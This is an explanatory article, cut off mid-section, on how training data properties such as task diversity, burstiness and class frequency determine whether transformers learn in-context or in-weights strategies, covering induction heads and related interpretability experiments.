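# How training data decides which algorithm a transformer learns

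## Algorithms, training data and random seeds: the basic ideas

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Today's large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but the network learns its algorithm for turning an input into an answer during training. Which algorithm it learns depends heavily on the training data. A transformer trained on only a few tasks may store those tasks in its weights, while the same transformer trained on many may learn a procedure that also works on tasks it wasn't trained on.

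A toy example shows how the two outcomes differ. Suppose every training sequence follows either y = 2x or y = −x. A sequence consists of a few pairs (x, y) and then a new x, for which the network must supply the y. One network stores both slopes and applies whichever fits the pairs better. Another stores neither slope and fits a line through the origin to the pairs. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new x of 3, both networks output 6. Suppose the pairs are instead (1, 1) and (2, 2), which follow y = x, a rule that was never in the training data. For the same new x, the line-fitting network outputs 3, which is right. The storing network outputs 6 again, because it can only apply one of its two slopes, and 2 fits the pairs better than −1.

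The scores on the two training rules would not have revealed this. If the y values are noisy, the storing network even does slightly better on those rules, because choosing between two slopes takes fewer examples than estimating a slope from scratch. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the full version of the experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They compared transformers with an ideal predictor that stores the rules and with ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line to noisy data.

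### Terms

A *task* is one rule that generates training sequences, such as one slope in the example above. *Task diversity* is the number of distinct tasks in the training data. A *memorizing solution* is an algorithm that works out which stored training task produced the input and applies it. It can work on input pairs that never occurred in training, as long as the rule behind them did. A *generalizing solution* estimates the rule from the input alone, so it also works on new tasks.

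*In-context learning* means using examples in the input to solve a task, without changing the weights. *In-weights learning* means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, without using the examples in the input. The line-fitting network is a clear example of in-context learning. A network that correctly names the animal in a photograph, regardless of which labelled photographs precede it in the input, is a clear example of in-weights learning. The storing network falls between the two because it uses the pairs to identify which slope applies, but the slope itself comes from the weights.

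A *regime* is a range of data settings over which training produces the same algorithm, for a given model size and training length. A *threshold* is the data setting at which the algorithm changes. The threshold can depend on model size. For example, Raventós and colleagues found that making their transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks at which it began to generalize.

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). They found that close to a threshold, networks trained independently with different seeds can learn different algorithms from data with the same number of tasks. Otherwise, one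 usually expects such networks to behave alike.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and numbers or arbitrary symbols in many experiments. The network keeps one vector for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes every layer as reading from it and adding a result back into it. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several *heads* working in parallel, and a head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better the match, the more information the head carries over from that position. Feedforward layers, also called MLPs, work on one position at a time and transform what the attention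 layers have brought in. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at each position into a prediction.

Training on *next-token prediction* adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that comes next, at every position of every training sequence. In the regression experiments, the network predicts each y from the pairs before it, and training reduces the squared error. Both objectives measure only the error on the training data, not which algorithm the network uses, so training could produce either the storing network or the line-fitting network.

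### Comparing outputs with ideal predictors

On artificial tasks, researchers can test fairly directly which algorithm a trained network runs. They write down the ideal predictor for each candidate strategy, feed the network inputs on which these predictors disagree, and measure which predictor the network's outputs match most closely. In the toy example, y = x is such an input. Raventós and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each ideal estimator. Gibson and colleagues wrote down four predictors for their Markov chains, two memorizing and two generalizing. They measured the network's distance from each with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, giving equal weight to sequences from the training chains and from new ones.

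This method answers the practical question of what the network does with a new task, and it takes little enough computation to repeat across hundreds of data settings and training times. But it only ranks the candidates that researchers have thought of, and it can't distinguish between candidates whose predictions agree. When the training data contained many chains, Gibson and colleagues found networks whose outputs were close to both a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, because both predictors gave every state nearly the same probability.

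A deeper limit is that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, so accuracy alone could not reveal any difference between them. The experiment also measured the smallest group of hidden units that carries the odd-or-even variable in each network, by swapping in the values those units take on another input and checking whether the output follows that input. With a required success rate above 90%, the smallest group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of that spread may come from the cutoff, since networks crossed it during training while their accuracy did not change, and a difference in size need not mean a difference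 in algorithm.

### The induction head

To go further, researchers have to open the network and look for *circuits*. A circuit is the set of attention heads and feedforward layers that together carry out a computation. The best-known circuit in transformers is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in small networks with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. Take the string A B ... A, where the dots stand for any other tokens:

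1. At the position of B, a head in the first layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record to the residual stream at B: the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer forms a query that matches positions with such a record of A.
3. The key at B contains the record, so the match is strong and the head attends to B.
4. The head copies B to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

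Two layers are necessary because an attention head scores a position by what the residual stream holds there. The residual stream at B would hold no information about the token before it unless an earlier head had copied it there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the previous token. With this change, one-layer transformers, which ordinarily show little in-context learning, acquired it.

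The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared next to each other in training, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues tested a language model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the part of training in which induction heads form. Afterwards, the model was better at completing the name "Dursleys", which the passage repeats. It was worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

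When the current token has occurred many times with different successors, the head can average over them. On a Markov chain, this average estimates the transition probabilities from the input alone, so an induction head can be a generalizing solution in the sense given above. The data also influence how quickly an induction head appears. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified transformer with a minimal task, the training time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length.

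### Measuring and intervening on circuits

The simplest evidence about a circuit comes from measuring where the heads attend. Gibson and colleagues measured how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Both values were high in the networks that generalized best, but only the first was high in the networks that memorized best. These measurements show that an attention pattern is present, but not whether the output depends on it.

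To test what a component contributes, researchers use *ablation*. They remove the component, or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure what the network can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on an artificial prediction task. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads barely affected performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so something else in it was also contributing.

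*Patching* copies an internal signal from a network's processing of one input into its processing of another. In the memorizing networks of Gibson and colleagues, the second attention layer condenses the sequence into a *task vector*, which later layers use to identify the task. The experimenters took this vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities, which is strong evidence that the vector encodes the task's identity.

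Interventions can also give misleading results. Olsson and colleagues warn that when two heads do the same job, removing one of them may change little. In a network with feedforward layers, removing a head may also disrupt a later layer for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Olsson and colleagues ran ablations only on their small models. For the large ones, with up to 13 billion parameters, their main evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window of training, and they acknowledged that some third change might cause both.

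A simple description of a component may also cover only part of what it does. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing the attention of an induction head in a two-layer transformer with the idealized rule. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head, and a rule that also matched longer strings recovered another 10%. Components that fit the same description may also be wired differently. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head, in which an earlier head looks up the position of the previous A and the later head attends one place further on. The two versions look the same to someone watching only what gets copied.

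### Why recurrence matters

Several explanations of a network may all score perfectly on the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single sub-network allowed several consistent readings of what its neurons represent. They also compared two rival algorithms with the whole network, and both matched it perfectly under intervention. Nobody can do this enumeration on a large language model, so we don't know how far the ambiguity extends there. The paper allows for a pragmatic answer, that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and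 manipulate the network, but anything stricter would need a further criterion.

*Recurrence* means finding the same algorithm or circuit in networks trained independently. The idea goes back to work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, and called this *universality*. Its evidence, which it described as anecdotal, was that neurons that respond to curves had been found in several image networks with different architectures, and that some low-level features had formed again in training on photographs of places instead of objects. The paper argued that without universality, research on circuits would shrink to a few especially important networks, just as hardly anyone would study anatomy in general if every animal species had an unrelated anatomy.

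*Recurrence* also affects how far to believe a single finding, because a mechanism seen once might be an accident of that run. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how networks develop during training, points out that when researchers find a circuit in the small version of GPT-2, they typically don't know whether it exists in the next larger version or under another seed. The paper argues that confirmation across such settings is what justifies confidence in the link between mechanism and behaviour. This is reasonable, but if the tests can't distinguish between two explanations of one network, repeating them on many other networks may not help.

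Different models may perform the same task using different circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family shared a consistent circuit with a few localized attention heads. Models from other families behaved similarly but spread the computation over many components. Model families differ in both training data and design, so we can't tell from such a comparison which of these caused the difference in circuits.

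The induction head has the strongest record of recurrence, but the training data behind that record varied little. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers of many sizes, training each one once. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The first dataset was web text and books with some computer code. They retrained their small models on a second dataset, of internet books only, and induction heads formed there as well. But both datasets are ordinary written material in which names and phrases recur, so copying what followed last time helps predict what comes next. In another comment on the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that how long an input must be for induction heads to form is generally a property of the data and not of the model.

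*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states universality with the same condition: similar networks trained on *similar data* form similar circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent evidence that shared internal representations may ultimately come from shared structure in the data. Suppose a hundred runs with different seeds all end in the same circuit, but all used data from the same side of a threshold. Their agreement rules out an accident of the seed, but it doesn't show whether the circuit would also form on the other side. Testing that requires changing the data rather than running more seeds.

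## Labelled images: how repetition and class frequency choose the strategy

Changing the data can move a transformer between in-context and in-weights learning even when every input keeps the same correct label throughout training. Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* using Omniglot, a dataset with 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. Each character is a class with its own number as a label.

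A training sequence contains eight images of characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network has to supply. Since a character's label never changes, the network can learn it in its weights, as an ordinary image classifier would. In a *bursty* sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight images, so the network can instead find a matching image and copy its label. A second character also appears three times, which stops the network from succeeding by copying the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters come at random from the full set, so the query's character is almost never among the eight images and the network has to rely on what it has learned in its weights.

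Both strategies give the right answer on a bursty sequence, so the experimenters used two more tests to tell them apart. In the examples below, letters stand for characters and the label numbers are illustrative.

| Sequence | Context | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training sequence | A 417, B 52, C 1203, A 417, B 52, B 52, D 88, A 417 | A | 417 |
| In-context test | E 1, F 0, F 0, E 1, E 1, F 0, E 1, F 0 | F | 0 |
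| In-weights test | B 52, C 1203, D 88, G 760, H 9, J 1541, K 300, M 615 | A | 417 |

In the in-context test, E and F are characters that never occurred in training, and the experimenters randomly assign them the labels 0 and 1 for each sequence, so the weights hold no useful information about them. The score compares only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the in-weights test, the labels are the same as in training, but none of the eight characters in the context matches the query. Copying a label from the context therefore fails, and guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

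### Which properties of the data mattered

In the main experiments, a small image-recognition network turned each image into a vector and passed it to a 12-layer transformer. Raising the proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. In some runs, in-context learning appeared early in training and then declined.

With the proportion of bursty sequences held at 90%, increasing the number of classes had a similar effect. Going from 100 to 1,600 classes improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. The 1,600-class network was much slower at in-weights learning even for the same number of exposures per class, so seeing each class less often does not fully explain the reduction. Rotating and flipping the characters to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects, but this may not be due to the number of classes alone. Some characters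 look the same after a rotation or a flip, so one image could have several labels. A separate experiment showed that giving a class several possible labels, with one of them used consistently within each sequence, also encourages in-context learning.

In-context learning tended to increase when the images within a class varied more, which surprised the experimenters. In the easiest condition, every class had a single image that never changed. They then added random noise to the pixels, and in the hardest condition they used all 20 drawings of each class. More variation makes recognition harder for both strategies, but in-context learning increased because the variation hurt in-weights learning more.

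All these changes helped one strategy at the expense of the other. To get both in one network, Stephanie Chan and colleagues made some classes much more common than others, using a *Zipfian* distribution, in which the class of rank *r* occurs with probability proportional to 1/*r*^α. A larger α makes the distribution more uneven. At α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the network learned in context but not in weights. As α rose, in-context learning declined and the network memorized the common classes. At α = 1, it did well on the in-context test and also on the in-weights test for the ten most common classes. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of about 1, although the best exponent for getting both strategies may differ with the training setup.

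The class frequencies suggest why mid-range values of α work. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of all draws, and the other 12,790 make up the rest. The model therefore gets plenty of practice on a few classes and plenty of data from classes that are hard to memorize. The same ten classes would make up less than 0.1% of draws at α = 0 and about 94% at α = 2.

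The coexistence has limits. The network stayed at chance on the in-weights test for classes outside the top ten, whatever the exponent. The in-context result also depends partly on the scoring. When Stephanie Chan and colleagues counted every possible label as an answer, instead of only 0 and 1, the networks trained with α = 1 did worse, though still clearly above chance, because they often gave a label from outside the context.

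The same data did not produce in-context learning in recurrent networks. The experiment replaced the transformer with either a plain recurrent network or an LSTM, a recurrent design with a gated memory, and trained them on 1,600 classes with 90% bursty sequences. No recurrent network rose above chance on the in-context test, across 15 combinations of learning-rate settings for each design at each of two depths. The recurrent networks were also no better than the transformer at in-weights learning, so a tendency to memorize can't explain the failure.

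### A network small enough to take apart

A 12-layer transformer with an image recognizer is hard to analyse. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced the main effects with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier, and used random vectors instead of images. Each item is its class's central vector plus some noise, rescaled to keep its length about the same. The data has four parameters: the number of classes *K*, the number of times *B* a class occurs in a sequence, the noise level ε, and the Zipf exponent α. There were 32 labels, so many classes shared each label, and a sequence again had eight labelled items before the query.

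Increasing *K*, *B* or ε favoured in-context learning, and α = 1 allowed both strategies, with in-weights learning again confined to the common classes. Reddy's network ended up with the in-weights solution whenever some sequences were non-bursty, whereas the larger transformer in the Omniglot experiments had learned in context with 10% non-bursty sequences. The small network's result is expected if training reaches the lowest loss, because memorized labels solve every sequence, including those with no matching item to copy from.

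To watch in-context learning form, Reddy added sequences with new classes, which the network could label only by using the context. Accuracy on them rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose roughly at random among the labels in the context, which is right one time in eight instead of one in 32. When accuracy jumped, the attention patterns of an induction head appeared in both layers at the same time.

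Reddy then built the induction head by hand, replacing the attention layers with a formula that has two adjustable numbers. One sets how strongly a token attends to its predecessor, and the other sets how strongly the query attends to a label whose recorded item matches it. Trained together with the classifier, this reduced model showed the same jump and reproduced the effects of all four data properties. This is strong evidence that those effects don't depend on anything else in the attention layers. Similarly, Muşat and colleagues later trained only the three of their simplified transformer's 19 adjustable quantities that made up the induction head. Learning followed nearly the same course, if anything slightly faster.

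### Why the induction head appears suddenly

Reddy explains the jump with a simplified formula for the loss. Let *a* be the strength of attention to the preceding token, *b* the strength of matching in the second layer, and *c* how well the classifier's output directions line up with the labels. If the context contains *N* different labels out of *L* in total, then

loss = log(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−z) + (L − N)·exp(−z′)),

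where z = c·(exp(y) − 1)/(exp(y) + 2N), z′ = c·exp(y)/(exp(y) + 2N), and y = b·exp(a)/(exp(a) + N). The term with *N* − 1 comes from the wrong labels in the context, and the term with *L* − *N* from the labels outside it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. At the start *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, and the loss is log *L*, the value for guessing among all the labels. While *c* is zero, changing *a* or *b* has no effect.
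2. Raising *c* reduces only the term for labels outside the context. The loss falls slowly towards log *N*, the value for guessing among the labels in the context.
3. Once *c* is large, raising *b* starts to separate the correct label from the other labels in the context. This makes it worthwhile to raise *a*, which in turn makes *b* more effective. The loss then drops quickly.

The formula predicts that the outcome will depend on the seed if every label appears in every context. In that case *L* = *N*, the term for outside labels vanishes, and there is nothing to learn in the slow phase. The loss is flat in all three directions at the starting point, and small fluctuations determine where training goes. In the reduced model, two of six seeds reached the in-context solution, while the other four settled slowly into a worse one. The full network also failed to learn the in-context solution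 reliably under this condition, although its training had been very similar across seeds when there were more labels than places in the context. Changing only the labels can therefore determine whether independently trained networks learn the same solution.

This explains the speed of the jump, but not which strategy the model learns. Reddy suggests that memorization and in-context learning develop independently at different rates. More classes and more noise slow down memorization, and more copies of the query's class speed up in-context learning. Whichever process brings the loss close to zero first leaves the other with little error to learn from. Nguyen and Reddy developed the idea in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024).

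### A gate between two predictors

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, start from errors instead of speeds. Their model has an in-weight predictor *g*, which uses only the query, and an in-context predictor *h*, which uses the labels in the context. A gate α, unrelated to the Zipf exponent, combines them for each input:

f = α·g + (1 − α)·h.

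In the ideal version, the gate is 1 if *g* has the lower expected error on that input, and 0 otherwise. A network can't directly measure its expected error on new data, but the losses it accumulates on fresh training examples serve as an estimate, because it predicts each example before training on it. The paper proves that, in the simplified model, standard gradient-based updates bring the gate close to the best choice.

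The in-weight predictor works like a table with one row per query, and a row improves each time its query occurs. One standard estimator adds half a count to every label before computing the proportions. If there are ten possible labels and the correct one never varies, after *n* occurrences the estimator gives the correct label a probability of (n + ½)/(n + 5).

The in-context predictor doesn't depend on *n*. It averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. Its error comes mostly from the items that don't match. Suppose three of eight items match, and each gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a non-matching item, the largest ratio possible in the setting Bryan Chan and colleagues use to plot their error bounds. The matching items then get about 82% of the total weight (3 × 7.4 out of 3 × 7.4 + 5). The predictor also mixes in a small uniform probability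 to avoid infinite losses, which lowers the correct label's probability to about 81%.

| Occurrences of the query | Probability of the correct label from the table | Probability from the context | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 81% | context |
| 5 | 55% | 81% | context |
| 18 | 80.4% | 80.9% | context |
| 19 | 81.3% | 80.9% | weights |
| 100 | 96% | 81% | weights |

Suppose training includes 10,000 sequences. A class that is the query in one sequence out of 100 occurs 100 times, so the gate selects the weights. A class that is the query in one sequence out of 2,000 occurs only five times, so the gate selects the context. The same network therefore uses both strategies on different inputs, like the networks trained with a Zipf exponent of 1. With 100,000 sequences, the rarer class occurs 50 times, and the gate selects the weights for it too.

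The other effects fit the same calculation. With extra classes, each one occurs less often, and noise within a class means the table needs more occurrences of that class. Bursty sequences add matching items to the context. When no item matches, the in-context predictor gives the correct label almost no probability, so the gate uses the weights even for a rare class.

Bryan Chan and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer transformer and found the patterns that the gate predicts. In their artificial data, five frequent classes supplied 90% of the queries and five rare classes the rest, and a single labelled item preceded each query. To see which strategy the network used, they swapped labels between classes in the test sequences, so that copying and memory gave different answers. As the training set grew, in-context learning disappeared sooner for the frequent classes than for the rare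 ones, with a period in between when the network used both strategies. With enough noise in the items, in-context learning persisted at every training set size.

The experiment also included a GRU, another recurrent design, which followed broadly the same trends as the transformer. The earlier failure of recurrent networks therefore doesn't apply to all recurrent designs. Finding a match among eight items probably demands more of a recurrent network's memory than checking a single item, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

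Two results fit the theory less well. On Omniglot images with heavy noise, a transformer trained only on sequences without a match never did better than one trained only on sequences with a match. Under the theory, the gate should therefore have kept using the in-context predictor, but the ordinary transformer still lost its in-context ability as the training set grew. When only one of four items in the context matched the query, the network never learned to use the context. The theory assumes that a good in-context predictor is available to the gate, and Bryan Chan and colleagues do not analyse how hard it is to learn.

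*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that the time a transformer needed to learn to look up a pair in its context grew with the 2.25th power of the number of pairs and the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs therefore multiplies the training time by almost five, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by about 1.7. This complicates the Omniglot result, because more classes can slow down in-context learning too, and they favour in-context learning only if they slow down memorization more. When Bryan Chan and colleagues added rare classes, in-context learning was harder to start but lasted longer.

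### How one circuit slows the other

The gate describes which predictor is better once both exist. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) calculate how the two predictors interfere with each other while they form, in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They study a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers that must complete a pair after seeing other pairs in the context. Common tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorize. Rare tokens never occur in more than one sequence, so the network can find their partners only in the context.

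Under idealized assumptions, the attention and output weights can be described by 28 quantities, and training changes mainly four of them. Three form an induction head, and the fourth stores the usual partners. The fourth grows first in their experiments. It already solves most examples with common tokens, and a solved example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights. Let *r* be the proportion of rare tokens and *v* the proportion of common tokens whose partner in the current sequence isn't the usual one. Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by the factor

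r + (1 − r)·v.

If both proportions are 10%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the signal it would otherwise get. With no rare tokens and no unusual partners, it gets almost none. Burstiness increases the signal, making the gradient *b* times as large when the matching pair occurs *b* times in a context with many other pairs.

These formulas make Reddy's race calculable, and they explain why rare classes, changing labels and bursts all help in-context learning. They don't cover everything in the Omniglot experiments, where memorizing 1,600 noisy image classes is slow and in-context learning can come first. Memorization comes first in the theory, perhaps partly because the theory assumes that the common tokens are interchangeable and describes all their memorized partners with a single quantity. The proof shows only that weights which fit the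 simple description continue to fit it during training. The evidence that ordinary starting weights move towards it is experimental.

The paper also reports a case in which the data determine the strategy but not the circuit that implements it. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues could change which version formed by varying two of the starting weights, and in some places the boundary between outcomes was sharp. Large starting weights in one version were not enough to determine the outcome, because the versions shared some heads and competed for others. Networks with different seeds could therefore all learn in context using an induction head, but build it in different layers.

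### Separate spaces for context and image

Another possible source of the conflict is that a standard transformer has to represent the query image and the information from the context in the same vector. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, examined this vector in the final layer of networks trained on the Omniglot task. In networks that were good at in-weights learning, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each character, but changing the character's label in the context hardly moved them. In networks that were good at in-context learning, the vectors shifted with the label, but the characters were poorly separated. A network trained with a Zipf exponent of α = 1 fell in between and was worse at each kind of learning than the networks that specialized in it, so the coexistence at this exponent looks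 more like a compromise.

The network's design also shifted the balance when the data stayed the same. A 12-layer transformer was better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than a 4-layer one. Widening the image recognizer's output from 64 to 512 numbers almost eliminated in-context learning, even though an extra layer reduced the output to 64 numbers again before it reached the transformer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network needs the context less when it has a richer description of the query. In terms of the gate, a better image recognizer may reduce the in-weight predictor's error.

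The correlation between clusters and abilities doesn't show that sharing a vector causes the conflict. Stronger evidence comes from an altered network that encodes the context and the query along separate pathways and combines the results only at the end, by taking their inner product. Chen and colleagues report that it kept both abilities under data settings where standard transformers lost one. But separate pathways change more about a network than where it stores information, so the improvement may have other causes. The experiments also covered only image classification and an artificial arithmetic task, where each answer is a single value, so it is unclear whether the design would work for running text.

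## The same image task trained for longer: in-context learning fades

The in-context learning that Stephanie Chan and colleagues found on the Omniglot task fades with longer training. They trained for 500,000 steps, or weight updates. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps on data that had strongly favoured in-context learning: 1,600 equally common classes, 20 drawings of each, and only bursty sequences. Accuracy on the in-context test kept rising past the point where the earlier runs had stopped, peaked, and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline in in-context learning.

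The network hardly ever sees the same sequence twice. At 32 sequences per step, it sees 1.6 billion sequences in 50 million steps, out of about 1.9 × 10²⁷ that the task can generate. But each of the 32,000 images is the query about 50,000 times over such a run, compared with about 500 times in the first 500,000 steps, so the network has far more opportunity to memorize the image's label.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues had seen in-context learning decline in some runs, but on data with non-bursty sequences, which copying can't solve. In the longer runs, copying could solve every training sequence, and in-context learning still faded. This also happens on tasks without images. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same rise and fall across its experimental settings when task diversity is moderate.

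### What changes the timing

Singh and colleagues varied the data and the network to see whether any change would make in-context learning last. Most changes affected only how strong it became or how quickly it faded.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent trend | About as steep |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 drawings per class instead of 10 | Higher | Steeper |
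| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slow |
| Zipf exponent 2 | In-context learning never appears | – |
| Longer vectors in the residual stream | Higher | Slower |

Extra classes helped more than extra drawings per class. With 256,000 images in total, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160. With 1,600 classes, 160 drawings per class also did worse than 20, so variation within a class helps in-context learning only up to a point.

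At a Zipf exponent of 1, the two strategies coexist only if training stops early enough. Singh and colleagues found no data setting that kept both indefinitely, and they concluded that stopping at the right time was their only effective way to get both.

They also replaced the images with token vectors taken from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens. In-context learning peaked lower and faded sooner. It was also more sensitive to the initial weights, and with one seed it never appeared. The image experiments had shown no such difference between seeds, although they used only two per setting.

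### Penalizing large weights

The most effective remedy in these experiments was *L2 regularization*, which favours small weights by adding a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. As Singh and colleagues increased the constant, in-context learning declined more slowly and then stopped declining, at least for as long as they trained. In-weights learning rose slightly and then faded instead. But with a constant above 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again and in-weights learning never developed.

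This suggests that copying from the context requires smaller weights than memorizing the labels. The change over training is the reverse of *grokking*, in which a network moves from memorization to a more general solution late in training. Regularization may help bring about grokking, and here it may keep the more general solution from being lost. However, the regularized networks learned little or nothing in their weights.

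Two further experiments suggest that in-context and in-weights learning compete. Penalizing only the attention weights did not stop the decline, but penalizing only the feedforward layers or only the image recognizer reduced it. Earlier research suggests that feedforward layers store learned associations, so the penalty may have worked by hindering memorization. Longer vectors in the residual stream also slowed the decline, perhaps because the two strategies had more room or perhaps because longer vectors improve in-context learning itself. To test these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Longer vectors consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which supports the explanation that the strategies had been competing for room. These experiments do not identify the circuits involved.

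### What replaces in-context learning

The networks that had stopped learning in context still labelled the training sequences correctly, but they did poorly on the in-weights test. In a variant of the experiment, they did better when the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong character. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated this result in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used a transformer small enough to analyse in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward layers. A separate, pretrained network turned the images into vectors.

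The training data came from the enlarged set of 12,800 Omniglot classes. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a query from the same class as one of them. Four tests, none matching the training data, distinguished the possible strategies. In the examples below, training always pairs character X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26.

| Test | Context | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
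| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 |
| In-weights | Y 25, Z 26 | X | 24 |
| Context-constrained | Y 24, Z 26 | X | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 by copying, 24 from memory |

The Flip test measures which strategy dominates when both are present. The context pairs X with 25, so a network that matches the images and copies the neighbouring label answers 25. A network that relies on the pairing from training answers 24, which the context places beside Y. Singh and colleagues scored 25 as correct, so a score of 1 means in-context learning dominates completely and 0 means memory does. For every test except the in-weights one, they compared only the network's outputs for the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50%.

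In-context learning dominated early in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted away from in-context learning until the Flip score reached 0. At 32 sequences per step, 20 million sequences is about 625,000 steps, so the small model made this shift much faster than the 12-layer model.

The strategy that took over is what Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL). The network had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it could use this knowledge only when the label appeared in the context. It reached 98.7% accuracy on the context-constrained test. On the in-weights test, accuracy reached only 0.08%, even in a run 16 times as long. That is above the guessing rate of 0.008% but far too low for pure in-weights learning to explain performance on the training data.

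This strategy is sufficient for the training data because the correct label is always one of the two in the context, so the network never has to select it from all 12,800. The storing network in the toy example of the two slopes is a similar mixture, but its input identifies the task, while the input here narrows down the possible answers.

### The second layer stays and the first changes

During the in-context phase, the network has an ordinary induction head. In the Flip example, the first layer records at label 25 that the preceding token was an image of X, so the second-layer head copies 25 at the query.

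Later, the first-layer heads attend mainly to their own position, so the head at label 24 has only the label to work with. Singh and colleagues believe that it learns to turn the label into something like a typical image of its class, which for 24 is an image of X. The second-layer head can then search as before, finding a record that resembles X at label 24 and copying 24. The researchers could not directly verify that the first layer produces typical images, but this would explain why the second layer hardly needs to change.

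The evidence for the switch comes from combining saved weights from different points in the same training run:

1. Singh and colleagues took the second layer and the output weights from the end of training, when CIWL dominated, and put them into earlier versions of the network. After the initial flat part of training, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the original versions. They still learned in context at the times when the originals had.
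2. They then fixed the first layer and the input embeddings at one moment and let the rest of the network advance to its later weights. Behaviour stayed almost as it had been at that moment.

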